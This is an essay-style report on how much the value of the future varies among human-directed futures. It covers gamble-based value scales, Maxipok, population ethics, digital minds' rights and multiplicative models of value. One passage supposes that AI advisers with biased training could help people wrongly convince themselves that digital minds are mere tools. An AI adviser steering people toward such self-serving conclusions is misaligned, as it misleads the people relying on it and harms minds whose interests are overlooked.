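# How much the value of the future varies among futures that humans direct

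## What is being asked, and how can the value of a whole future be measured?

Philosophers writing about humanity's long-term prospects have mostly asked how likely people are to survive the coming centuries and how great the loss would be if they did not. Fewer have asked how good the future would be if people do survive. One answer is that if people stay in charge of their own affairs, almost any direction they take will lead to a good future, so the differences between these futures hardly matter. The opposing answer is that these futures could differ in value by factors of thousands or more, and that avoiding disaster is only part of what people can hope for. The dispute is mainly an ethical one about what makes the whole history of a civilisation good, but it also depends on guesses about what people will want and how long the effects of their early choices will last.

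In this report, a future is *human-directed* if humanity survives and people, their institutions, or successors they have chosen control what happens in it. The definition includes successors because the future may be very long. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that it would not be concerning in itself if *Homo sapiens* gradually evolved into another species.

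In one future that humans direct, a hundred billion people live on Earth and elsewhere in the solar system, happy, free and at peace. In another, people have settled a great many other stars, where they live under similar laws and just as peacefully. Could the second future be worth a thousand times as much as the first? Someone could reasonably hold that more people living well is simply more of a good thing, while someone else could hold that the smaller society already has nearly everything worth wanting. It also isn't yet clear what "a thousand times as much" would mean.

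People who argue about this may be defending different claims. One is that human-directed futures vary widely in value. Another is that the differences are predictable in expectation, meaning that today's evidence lets us identify some futures or actions as better bets than others. The first claim can be true without the second. Two futures could differ a thousandfold in value while nobody alive had any grounds for guessing which was better, and the difference would then be no use to anyone making a decision. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper criticising an optimistic argument, defends this kind of doubt about predictability. It argues that so many unknown factors will interact to produce the future that there is no principled way to put a precise probability even on its being good.

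The view that human-directed futures are all similar in value opposes both claims, and it also has two versions with very different implications. Nearly all of these futures may come close to the best that humanity could achieve, in which case anyone who cares about the long run can concentrate on survival and not worry about the rest. Or nearly all of them may fall far short of the best, with values near the bottom of the range. Survival would then achieve surprisingly little, because almost everything worth having would lie in a few rare futures.

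The dispute is about how much value varies among human-directed futures that look fine. Wide variation is easy to show if tyrannies are included, because a permanent dictatorship run by people is also a human-directed future, and hardly anyone denies that it would be far worse than a free society. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts a stable global totalitarian regime that never ends as an *existential catastrophe*, a term that covers both extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future.

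### A scale made of gambles

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill supply a unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define quantities of value by comparing certain outcomes with risky ones, which is the standard method in decision theory. They begin by fixing two points. Extinction, with no morally valuable successor to replace humanity, gets the value 0. A *best feasible future* gets the value 1. This is a future as good as things would be if they went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go according to a well-informed probability distribution. (So it is not the best outcome that physics allows. By construction there is about one chance in ten thousand of doing at least that well.)

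We can place any other future on the scale by comparing having it for certain with a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The certain future is better if *p* is tiny, and the gamble is better if *p* is close to 1. At some probability in between, the two are equally good. That probability is the future's value, because the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. For example, a future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction.

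The standard test case is *common-sense utopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill's term for a fuller version of the solar-system society above. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have a wide range of cultures and groups to join. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or non-biological beings. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the same example and appeals to the common-sense intuition that no possible future is good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

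That intuition is widely shared, I suspect, but it settles less than it appears to.

Refusing the bet shows only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001. Someone who values it at 0.5 or above would also have to refuse the coin flip.

The answer depends heavily on one's moral view. In an illustration with invented numbers, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a utilitarian view with no upper limit to value, and 0.8 on a view with a limit. The same society is therefore as good as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a best feasible future on the first view, and a four-in-five chance on the second. Any number on this scale is relative to a moral view. All views share the same 0 and 1 only by convention, so the scale does not show that the same amount is at stake on each.

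Two thresholds recur in the literature. A *near-best future*, which some authors call a eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly great future* has at least 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to these cut-offs, since going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. But the thresholds show how demanding the scale is. A 60% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is worth at least 0.54, so it is better than the certainty of any future that falls short of mostly great, including futures that would be marvellous to live in. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this makes it far from obvious that most futures fall short. Anyone who claims that a happy, peaceful civilisation is worth 0.1 must prefer a gamble in which humanity probably dies out but might reach a near-best future.

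On this scale, the ratio between two futures' values can be large even when the difference is small. If two futures are worth 0.001 and 0.000001, the better one is worth a thousand times as much, but the difference between them is slightly less than the value of a 0.1% chance of a best feasible future. Choices under risk depend on the difference, so futures near the bottom of the scale can be practically alike even when one is worth many times another.

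Some futures are worse than extinction, so their values are below zero. Gambles can measure these values too, with extinction as the certain option. Suppose that a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future, and otherwise a terrible future, is exactly as good as extinction. The terrible future then has the value −*p*/(1 − *p*). If a 50% chance of the best future is enough to balance it, its value is −1; if a 90% chance is needed, its value is −9. Values can be lower still. In the same invented illustration, on one view, the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000, so the odds in favour of the best future would have to be ten thousand to one to compensate for the risk of the worst.

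Greaves measures the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Zero on this scale represents a future in which that extinction happens, and the universe that remains need not be empty or worthless. The pleasures of aliens whom nobody ever contacts don't count, because they would exist either way. Since every value is a difference from this baseline, nobody has to find an absolute zero of goodness first.

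### Moral views that do not fit the scale

These numbers exist only for moral views whose ranking of prospects meets the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for expected utility theory. The ranking must be complete (of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good) and transitive (if A is better than B, and B than C, then A is better than C). It must be continuous, so that anything ranked between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the two. It must also satisfy independence, so that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two prospects never reverses their order.

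Completeness is the condition that people most often have reason to reject. Consider a future rich in knowledge and art, and another rich in simple pleasure. A person might judge that neither is better and that they are not equally good, because their goods are too different to compare. For that person, there may be no single probability at which the gamble is exactly as good as the certain future, only a range of probabilities over which the two can't be compared. Continuity also excludes some views, such as the view that no amount of happiness could make up for any risk, however small, of a grave injustice. People don't have to be consequentialists to meet these conditions, since they can rank all outcomes and still think it wrong to bring about the best one by certain means.

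A scale that sets extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1 can also fail for people who do not think extinction would be bad. Greaves lists several reasons for this view: giving suffering much more weight than happiness, thinking that humans do more harm to other animals than their own lives are worth, or holding some versions of the view that ethics concerns benefits to particular people, so that nobody loses by never existing. If extinction is at least as good as a best feasible future, the scale makes no sense, and Greaves suggests that such views would need some other benchmark. People who hold them can still believe that the value of the future varies widely, for example because they think a permanent tyranny would be vastly worse than a free society.

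### What ease of imagining shows

The two futures at the start are equally easy to imagine, and on some moral views they differ enormously in value. This doesn't show that the value of the future is highly uncertain, because a future can be easy to imagine and still be unlikely.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen. Consider a story about a future in which people have settled other stars. It contains ten details, such as how people govern themselves, how long they live and whether they keep their religions. If each detail has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A story with only the first two details has a probability of 64%.

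We also can't get probabilities by giving equal odds to whatever seems equally imaginable, because the result depends on how we group the possibilities. If we sort futures by whether people stay in the solar system or leave it, equal odds give staying a probability of one half. If we then divide leaving into futures where one group claims most of the stars and futures where many groups share them, equal odds give staying one third, even though we have learned nothing new about the world.

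*Beyond Existential Risk* warns against a related mistake, inferring what is likely from what is possible. Almost all ways of arranging matter do not produce a working car, but it doesn't follow that General Motors is unlikely to produce one, because people choose which arrangements to make, and the ones they choose are a tiny, unrepresentative fraction. Likewise, a long list of conceivable mediocre futures doesn't show that people will end up in one, and a vivid description of a splendid future doesn't show that they have much chance of reaching it.

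The case for wide variation requires that futures of very different value each have a substantial probability. Suppose one future is worth 0.8 and another 0.01, on a scale where 1 is about as good as things get. If each has an even chance, the expected value is 0.405, and shifting ten percentage points of probability from the worse to the better adds 0.079, which is a large gain on this scale. If the better future instead has one chance in a million, the difference in value between the two is the same, but the better future contributes less than a millionth to the expected value, and the sensible forecast is 0.01.

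These probabilities depend on what people are assumed to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how often futures would turn out mostly great if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those might be. They call the target narrow if that probability is below about 1%. They compare this to a voyage to an uninhabited island, where the size of the island is separate from how well the crew navigates. Success could still be likely with a narrow target, but only if people steered towards it.

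We may also misjudge how good an imagined future would be, apart from how likely it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest an analogy with the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people who get what they wanted to become used to it and want something more. A rich and peaceful world looks nearly perfect to us, but its inhabitants might see how much better things could be, and so might people at each later stage. This is fairly weak evidence, because changing expectations affect how contented people are, and a civilisation could be close to the best feasible even if its citizens were discontented. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the analogy can also mislead in another way, because a future might lose most of its potential value without making anybody in it discontented. Either way, the feeling that an imagined society is "about as good as it gets" is a poor guide to whether its value is 0.9 or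 0.1.

### Where the question comes from

Early statements of the stakes dealt mostly with how good the future could be, and less with how much it might vary. The philosopher Derek Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* in 1984 by arguing that the worst thing about human extinction would be the loss of all the lives and achievements that could have followed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that because a vast population could one day live happily among the stars, utilitarians should care less about how fast humanity gets there than about whether it gets there at all. He also proposed *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb that anyone acting out of impartial concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

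Maxipok does not distinguish among OK outcomes, and in 2013 two writers were examining what that category contains. In February Paul Christiano published *Why might the future be good?*, a blog post that contrasts two reasons for optimism. One is that people who want good lives for themselves might bargain their way to a world that is good to live in. The other is that some people might have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world better. The post is an early example of asking what would make a future run by people valuable, rather than how to ensure there is one.

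Three months later, Nick Beckstead argued in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He called that path the world's *trajectory* and suggested thinking of it as a collection of graphs over time, showing wealth, happiness, scientific knowledge and how well things are going overall. Curing a child's blindness has an immediate benefit and may also slightly speed the world along its existing trajectory, whereas a *trajectory change* alters the trajectory itself. One of his examples is the framing of the United States Constitution, because different delegates could easily have written a different document, and the document became hard to change once it was in force.

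Beckstead's central observation is that an existential risk of some percentage lowers the expected value of the future by that percentage. Anything else that makes the whole future better or worse by some fraction changes its expected value in the same way, and teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might do this. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as the extreme case of a trajectory change. Keeping the two apart is clearer, so here *trajectory change* means a lasting change in how good the future is, other than a change in the chance of existential catastrophe.

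*Beyond Existential Risk* separates them with a formula. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and count catastrophe as worth roughly nothing. Compare some action *x* with a baseline *b* in which one wastes the time or money. The gain in expected value is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from a better future if no catastrophe occurs. In these terms, Maxipok is the claim that, in the most important decisions, any option that does nearly as much good as possible overall also does nearly as much good as possible through the first term.

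Replying to Beckstead in 2013, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He conceded that the concept is less useful if many roughly equally plausible scenarios vary continuously in value. *Beyond Existential Risk* turns his condition into a thesis called *Dichotomy*, which holds that possible futures form one cluster at or near zero value and another at some high value, with little probability between them, and that nothing we do can move an outcome out of the two clusters. Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can affect the chance of catastrophe and if differences within each cluster are small compared with the gap between the clusters. The paper considers several defences of Dichotomy, including the idea that good societies converge on the best one, and rejects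 them all.

Dichotomy is compatible with enormous differences in value among human-directed futures. Suppose that common-sense utopia is permanent and worth only 0.0001. It then belongs in the cluster near zero, along with extinction, while some other peaceful society run by people belongs near the top. Read literally, the definition of existential catastrophe would also cover this utopia, since humanity would have lost 99.99% of its potential for good. A follower of Maxipok who accepted those numbers would have to work to prevent a world of a hundred billion free and happy people, because it would not be an OK outcome.

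## How could two prosperous human futures differ greatly in value?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a society like common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, could lose most of its possible value through a single flaw that nobody living there notices. They therefore disagree with "easygoing liberalism", the view that if people are rich and free, they will arrange the lives they prefer, and it hardly matters which lives those are.

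We can examine that claim by comparing pairs of futures that differ in one decision. In each pair, both futures are rich and peaceful, people run them, and their citizens are content.

### One decision apart

Two prosperous futures could differ greatly in value because of the legal status they give *digital minds*, possible future computer-based beings whose interests would matter morally. The law might give these minds rights, or it might treat them as it treats software today, as property that owners can use as they like. Digital minds could greatly outnumber biological people, and if their wellbeing counts equally, most of the wellbeing in the world would be theirs. With a thousand digital minds for every human, perfect lives for all the humans would account for only about a thousandth of what matters. Common-sense utopia rules out almost all suffering, but a future in which digital minds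 are owned could still be far less valuable if their lives are much worse than they could have been.

On other moral views, the society of owners loses value for different reasons. Switching off a digital mind, or altering it enough, may kill it, in which case the society causes death on an enormous scale. It may also be wrong to own a being with moral status, even if that being enjoys its work. But granting digital minds full rights is risky too. If they can vote and their numbers grow faster than the human population, they will soon hold most of the votes, and anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important may regard the result as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile. The clearest example of a dividing case in *Good v. Optimal Futures*, an online essay on how much good futures differ, is a future full of simulated minds, which is vastly better than the alternatives if those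 minds matter and worthless if they don't.

The owners might easily miss their mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people could convince themselves that digital minds are mere tools through motivated reasoning, with some help from AI advisers whose training was biased. The minds might not complain either, since whoever designs a mind may also be able to choose what it wants.

People will also determine, deliberately or not, how many lives there are. Suppose the same resources could support a billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each, or a trillion people with 2 each. (The units are arbitrary, and 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.) The *total view* in population ethics adds up everyone's wellbeing. On that view the small population is worth 100 billion and the large one 2 trillion, so choosing the small one loses 95% of the available value.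 A *critical-level view* subtracts a positive threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding. With a threshold of 5, the small population is worth 95 billion and the large one minus 3 trillion, which makes the large one worse than extinction on this view. *Variable-value views*, which combine total and average wellbeing, can also favour the small population.

The length of lives raises the same difficulty. If a life ten times as long is only three times as good, a small population of extremely long-lived people wastes most of its resources on the total view. On a critical-level view, digital minds that run for one task and then stop might be happy throughout but not live long enough to reach the threshold, so each of them would make the world worse. Nobody in any of these societies has an obvious grievance. People in a small population lose nothing by being few, and the people who would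 have made it larger can't object because they never exist.

The value of a prosperous future also depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that only the quality of conscious experience matters. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and preference-satisfactionists hold that wellbeing is getting what you want. Today the three theories have similar practical implications, because money, education and health help on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the theories to curves that all pass through the same few points and diverge wildly elsewhere. A civilisation that can design new kinds of beings would have to choose between them. It could fill its territory with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss with no real autonomy or growth, or with people who strive, learn, make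 art and fall in love. Choosing the happiness machines would lose almost everything of value on an objective-list theory, while choosing the striving people would be a tremendous waste of resources if hedonism is true. Each population would be satisfied by its own standard, and there is little evidence today about which standard is right.

The allocation of resources in space could matter as much, because the first wave of settlement may claim nearly everything people will ever be able to reach. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, the few people most willing and able to grab resources might end up with most of them. Giving everyone alive at the time an equal share would avoid that, but if trade is limited, it would leave a great deal with people who have no use for it or use it badly. Some environmentalists, and some people who care above all about preventing suffering, would reject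 both arrangements and keep most of the accessible universe as a permanent nature reserve. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than a barren rock would regard the reserve as a loss of most possible value. Daily life on Earth could be the same in all three futures, because it wouldn't depend on who owns distant stars.

In the last pair, one society tolerates some suffering, perhaps because preventing it would mean interfering with how people choose to live, while the other interferes to prevent it. Suppose that one life in a thousand is miserable in the tolerant society. If a miserable life is as bad as a happy life is good, the misery reduces the society's value by about 0.2%. If it is a thousand times as bad, the misery cancels out the value of all the happy lives. The citizens may know all about the misery and think that freedom justifies it, so any mistake they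 are making is about how much the misery matters. People who value autonomy highly would say that the interfering society had made the serious mistake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible errors. A broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. People might fill the world with identical lives, each as good as possible, when variety matters too. Some groups might live short natural lives while others live extraordinarily long and wonderful ones, which would be a catastrophe if inequality is bad in itself. The first generation able to lock in its values might do so without having thought them through. Stranger errors on the list include mistakes about infinite value, about whether we live in a simulation, and about acausal trade (a kind of bargaining between civilisations that can never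 communicate). A society could also do great harm by worrying so much about moral error that it became meddlesome, timid or paranoid.

A wrong discount rate could also make a prosperous future much less valuable. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, gives an example in which people in 2100 can make the next year better by some amount, but doing so makes every year from 2250 onwards worse by half that amount, for a million years. Someone who discounts the future steeply enough would accept this trade, while someone who gives all years equal weight never would. At the example's own rate of 2% a year, the discounted losses still outweigh the gain, but at 3% they come to about a fifth of it. The people harmed by the decision are born into the worse world and have no other to compare it with.

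People may also disagree about how much the future should change. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts those who think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values with those who think it must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. Both groups want to avoid disaster, but they could disagree profoundly about what should follow.

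Most of these decisions have no cautious option that is nearly ideal on every reasonable view. But the length of the list overstates the danger, because whichever moral view is correct, only some of the items will be real errors on that view. A strict hedonist cares about ownership, inequality and identical lives only as far as they affect how anyone feels. Someone who thinks digital minds have no moral standing can ignore every item about how people treat them.

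### Moral catastrophes that nobody noticed

Moorhouse and MacAskill appeal to history to answer sceptics who doubt that contented, well-informed people would make such errors. Since the rise of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women, cruel punishments or ranks fixed by birth, and often not even the victims found it obvious that these things were wrong. They argue that moral beliefs, not a lack of resources, sustained these arrangements. They add that a catastrophe is happening now, since tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year.

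The philosopher Evan Williams gives the fullest version of the historical argument in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). Williams argues by induction that almost every past society was guilty of terrible wrongs without knowing it, and that we have no better grounds for confidence than they had. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people, and had no way of seeing how much moral progress remained. Williams concedes that some generation may eventually get everything right, but thinks ours is unlikely to be the one, because that generation's parents will probably have got nearly everything right, and our parents grew up with racial segregation.

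He supports this with a second argument, which doesn't depend on history. A society can be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms them, what we owe to the distant poor, how to punish, and when to fight, and it can often err in opposite directions. If human fetuses have a full right to life, the United States tolerates about a million killings a year. If consciousness is what matters, and pigs have even a hundredth as much of it as we do, the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year is a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, then about a million women a year accept life-changing burdens after accidental pregnancies because their culture has falsely taught them that they should. Williams supposes that we are 95% confident of avoiding catastrophe on each of fifteen independent questions. Our probability of avoiding it on all fifteen is then 0.95^15, or about 46%.

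That figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a society gets either all fifteen beliefs right or all fifteen wrong, depending on whether its moral judgement is sound, the probability that it makes no errors is 95%. If the errors exclude one another, as punishing too harshly excludes punishing too leniently, their probabilities add up to 75%, which leaves only a 25% chance of no errors. Williams mentions that errors can exclude one another, which strengthens his case, but not that they may cluster, which would weaken it.

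Williams's argument also falls short of showing that most value is lost. By a moral catastrophe he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility, and his benchmark is roughly a million victims a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill mean a sufficiently large loss of value, regardless of who is to blame. A million people is about 0.3% of a country of 300 million. On many moral views, a society could commit an atrocity of that size and still achieve most of the good it could, though it would still be an atrocity. The record is therefore strong evidence that societies overlook grave wrongs, but much weaker evidence that they miss most of what they could achieve.

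Moorhouse and MacAskill try to close the gap by going through present-day moral outlooks one at a time. Many religious believers think most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality and alienated work. These people can't all be right, but whichever of them is right, the world has gone badly wrong. The selection of outlooks weakens the argument, because people tend to rally around moral views that find something wrong with the world, and a view on which things are mostly fine is unlikely to start a movement.

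Common-sense utopia also differs from the past societies on which the induction rests. Most of the wrongs we now recognise in those societies had human victims who suffered visibly, and many of those victims protested or rebelled. Common-sense utopia has no such victims, so its flaws would have to be harder to notice, such as people who never exist or minds that want less than they could have. History offers few clear examples of such flaws. Animal farming is probably the nearest, since animals can't argue their case.

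All this assumes that later judgements can be better than earlier ones, not just different. Williams says he is writing for moral realists, who believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. MacAskill replies that the argument also works for people who reject moral facts, because they can still ask which preferences they would have after ideal reflection and worry that the future will fall short of those. That seems right, but it means a later society's judgement has authority only if its members reached it by reflecting well. Whether people would find and correct such errors is a separate question.

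### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill model how a single flaw could remove most of a future's value. They score a future between 0 and 1 in each of several respects, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and multiply the scores to get its value. In their example, the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

To see how the value of futures would be distributed, Moorhouse and MacAskill draw each score independently at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five scores, the expected value of the product is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures have a value below 0.034. One in a thousand has a value above about 0.48, which Moorhouse and MacAskill take here as the best feasible level. (The 99.99th percentile, which defines a best feasible future elsewhere in their essay, is about 0.64.) So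 a future that is better than three quarters of the alternatives has only about 7% of the value of the one-in-a-thousand future.

This result depends mostly on multiplying the scores and on treating them as independent. The table shows what happens to the same five scores without these assumptions. Averaging the scores lets a good one make up for a bad one. If the scores are perfectly correlated, a society does equally well in every respect, and the product is a single score raised to the fifth power. The last column gives the share of futures that are mostly great, meaning that they have at least half the value of the 99.99th percentile under the same rule.

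| How the five scores combine | Mean | Median | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, independent scores | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 0.6% |
| Product, perfectly correlated scores | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Average, independent scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 62% |

If we multiply independent scores to get a future's value, fewer than 1% of futures are mostly great, which puts them below the level at which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a target narrow. If we average the same scores instead, most futures are mostly great. If we multiply scores that are correlated, mostly great futures are about twenty times as common as when the scores are independent, but about seven out of eight futures still fall short.

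The table also bears on how much futures vary in value. The standard deviation of the product is about 0.06 when the scores are independent and 0.25 when they are perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, one society can get everything right while another gets everything wrong, which leaves a large gap between them. Independent errors bring nearly all futures close to zero, where they differ by large ratios but small amounts. The model with the most pessimistic forecast is therefore also one in which most randomly chosen pairs of futures are nearly equal in value on the absolute scale that matters for gambles.

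The result also depends on two more assumptions. The first is that each score is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, which means that people are as likely to do terribly as to do well in each respect. If each score instead falls evenly between 0.8 and 1, the mean product is 0.59 and more than nine futures in ten are mostly great, even though the scores still multiply and are still independent. The second assumption is the number of factors. Splitting "autonomy" into freedom of movement and freedom of thought, with a separate random score for each, halves the expected value of the future without adding any information about the world. With ten factors, the mean is about 0.001. Nobody knows how many factors there are or has a rule for counting them, so the 0.03 in the original example isn't an estimate of the future's expected value.

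### Why should the scores multiply?

One argument for multiplication is arithmetic. If the value of a future is the amount of resources people use times the value they get from each unit, then a vast civilisation that gets almost nothing from each unit is worth almost nothing. A commenter on *Good v. Optimal Futures* proposes a similar formula with three factors: the resources humanity can reach, the quality of its values and the efficiency with which it acts on them. The argument is hard for a total utilitarian to dispute, but it is less compelling on views where value does not grow in proportion to resources. It also supports multiplying only two or three factors, not a long list.

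Moorhouse and MacAskill explain larger differences in value by suggesting that some goods are worth less without others. A world of happy, free clones could be far from ideal because it lacks variety, and so could a world of varied, happy drones that people have engineered for their tasks, because the drones lack freedom. The two also compare a future to a person's life. Someone with good relationships, material comfort and every other advantage, but also chronic pain or severe depression, may have wellbeing closer to the median than to that of the most fortunate people.

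Their comparison does count against simple averaging, where one failure out of five lowers the total by only a fifth, but it doesn't establish that the factors multiply. If a life's value were the product of its parts, someone with a score near zero for physical comfort would have a life hardly worth living, however much love and achievement it contained. Many people in constant pain would deny that this is true of them. Their other analogy is with wealth, which has roughly the skewed distribution that multiplying many factors would produce. This shows that the causes of wealth can multiply, but leaves open whether the goods in a life do.

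Even if a good future needs every one of its ingredients, the loss from a single flaw could be moderate. For example, a future's value could be the geometric mean of its five scores, which is the fifth root of their product. A zero on any score would still make the value zero, and a bad score would still lower the value more than it would in an ordinary average. But the average value across futures would be about 0.40, and roughly a third of futures would be mostly great. For the six scores above, the same method (with a sixth root) gives 0.53 instead of 0.021. The feeling that happiness is worth little without freedom fits the product and its root equally well. To choose between them, people would have to say which gambles between flawed futures and extinction they would accept, and most people's intuitions about that are not precise enough.

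Objective-list theorists can also add up the values of different goods, so that a world with both knowledge and friendship has the sum of the two. On that view, a civilisation without friendship loses only the value that friendship would have contributed.

The scores may not be independent. Some would tend to rise together, since careful reasoning about digital minds probably comes from the same habits and institutions as careful reasoning about wellbeing or punishment. Others could pull against each other. For example, a society that prevents all suffering may have to give up some autonomy to do it. The model also assumes that the whole civilisation settles each issue once. If a hundred societies of equal size settled the issues separately, the value of the whole would be the average of a hundred products, and it would almost always lie between 0.02 and 0.05. Such futures would all be about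 equally good, but far below what a united and lucky civilisation could reach.

### Futures worse than extinction

A future worth 0.03 is still better than extinction, and it may be wonderful. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value would be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm removed might score close to zero on this scale, even though people in it would still feel joy and make discoveries.

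An obvious objection to the model is that nothing in it can fall below zero. People could spread suffering wildlife to other planets, keep digital minds in misery, or punish wrongdoers without limit, and a civilisation that did any of this on a large scale could be worse than no civilisation at all. Population ethics adds less obvious cases, such as the trillion people with lives just above zero, whose existence makes the world worse on a critical-level view.

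A sensible way to repair the model is to let only one score run from −1 to 1, as a measure of whether the society's way of life is good or bad overall, and keep the other four between 0 and 1 as measures of things like size, duration and efficiency. If every score could be negative, two negative scores would multiply to a positive one, and a society could count as good because it was both cruel and tyrannical. If the way-of-life score is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, half of all futures are worse than extinction and the average future has a value of zero. The middle 99.8% of futures then run from about −0.42 to 0.42, nearly twice the range that the original model allows.

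A negative score also reverses the effect of raising the other four. Suppose the negative score is −0.5 and the others are all 0.5, which gives a value of about −0.03. If the society raises those four scores to 0.9, by growing larger, lasting longer and wasting less, the value falls to about −0.33. These improvements look the safest in the original model, but they increase the value only when the fifth score is positive.

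The *Better Futures* essays mostly set negative futures aside. Moorhouse explains in the thread that he and MacAskill did so to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or not worth attention. MacAskill's supplement with Philip Trammell assumes that the expected value of the future is positive if humanity survives. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, but he also gives bads such as suffering more weight than goods. His personal estimate, from unpublished draft work, is four to ten times as much.

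Suppose we add that weight to the repaired model, so that bad futures count *w* times as much as good ones of the same size. If good and bad futures have the same distribution of sizes, the average value of a future is zero when the share of bad futures is 1/(1 + *w*). That share is one in five for a weight of four and one in eleven for a weight of ten.

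## Does the answer depend on how value grows with resources?

A flaw can remove most of a future's value only if much more value was available. One may reasonably doubt that a future could be much better than common-sense utopia, the society of a hundred billion happy people around our sun. A second such society around another star would also be good, but perhaps less important than the first, and the billionth might hardly matter.

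Most people's attitude to risk seems to fit this. Many who wouldn't trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better would probably refuse a 50% chance too, which puts the utopia's value at 0.5 or more. By that standard the utopia is a mostly great future, and presumably so are countless other free and prosperous societies that differ from it in their details. This is the strongest argument that good human-directed futures are all similar in value.

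A *bounded view*, on which value cannot exceed some upper limit, captures the thought. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a simple version:

*V* = *f*(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the wellbeing levels of everyone who ever lives, and *f* always increases but never passes its limit. For example, let *W* be total wellbeing, measured in common-sense utopias, and let *f*(*W*) = *W*/(*W* + 0.25), which has a limit of 1. One utopia is then worth 0.8, so only a fifth of all possible value is left to gain. Ten utopias are worth 0.976, and a thousand are worth 0.9998.

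A bound on value also helps with the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximises expected value should pay any price to play. If value is bounded, the prizes eventually stop getting much better, and for any given price there is some chance of winning so small that no prize could justify paying that price.

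The limit has to fall within a fairly narrow range. Most surviving futures won't get near it if it is too high, and there is little left to gain from humanity's survival if it is so low that the world has almost reached it already.

### Views without a limit

On a *linear view*, attainable value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. Each large region of space adds its own value, regardless of what happens in the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies humanity could ever affect at 20 billion. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would therefore achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is attainable, unless somebody else put the other galaxies to very good use. Common-sense utopia occupies one star system out of roughly 10^22 within reach. If every system could hold about as much value,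 this utopia would achieve close to 10^-22 of what is attainable.

Linear views contradict common sense about some gambles. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The gamble has an expected value of at least 0.000009, about 10^17 times the value of the utopia. Philosophers call such verdicts *fanatical* because a tiny chance of something enormous outweighs a certainty of something wonderful, and many consider this a serious objection to linear views.

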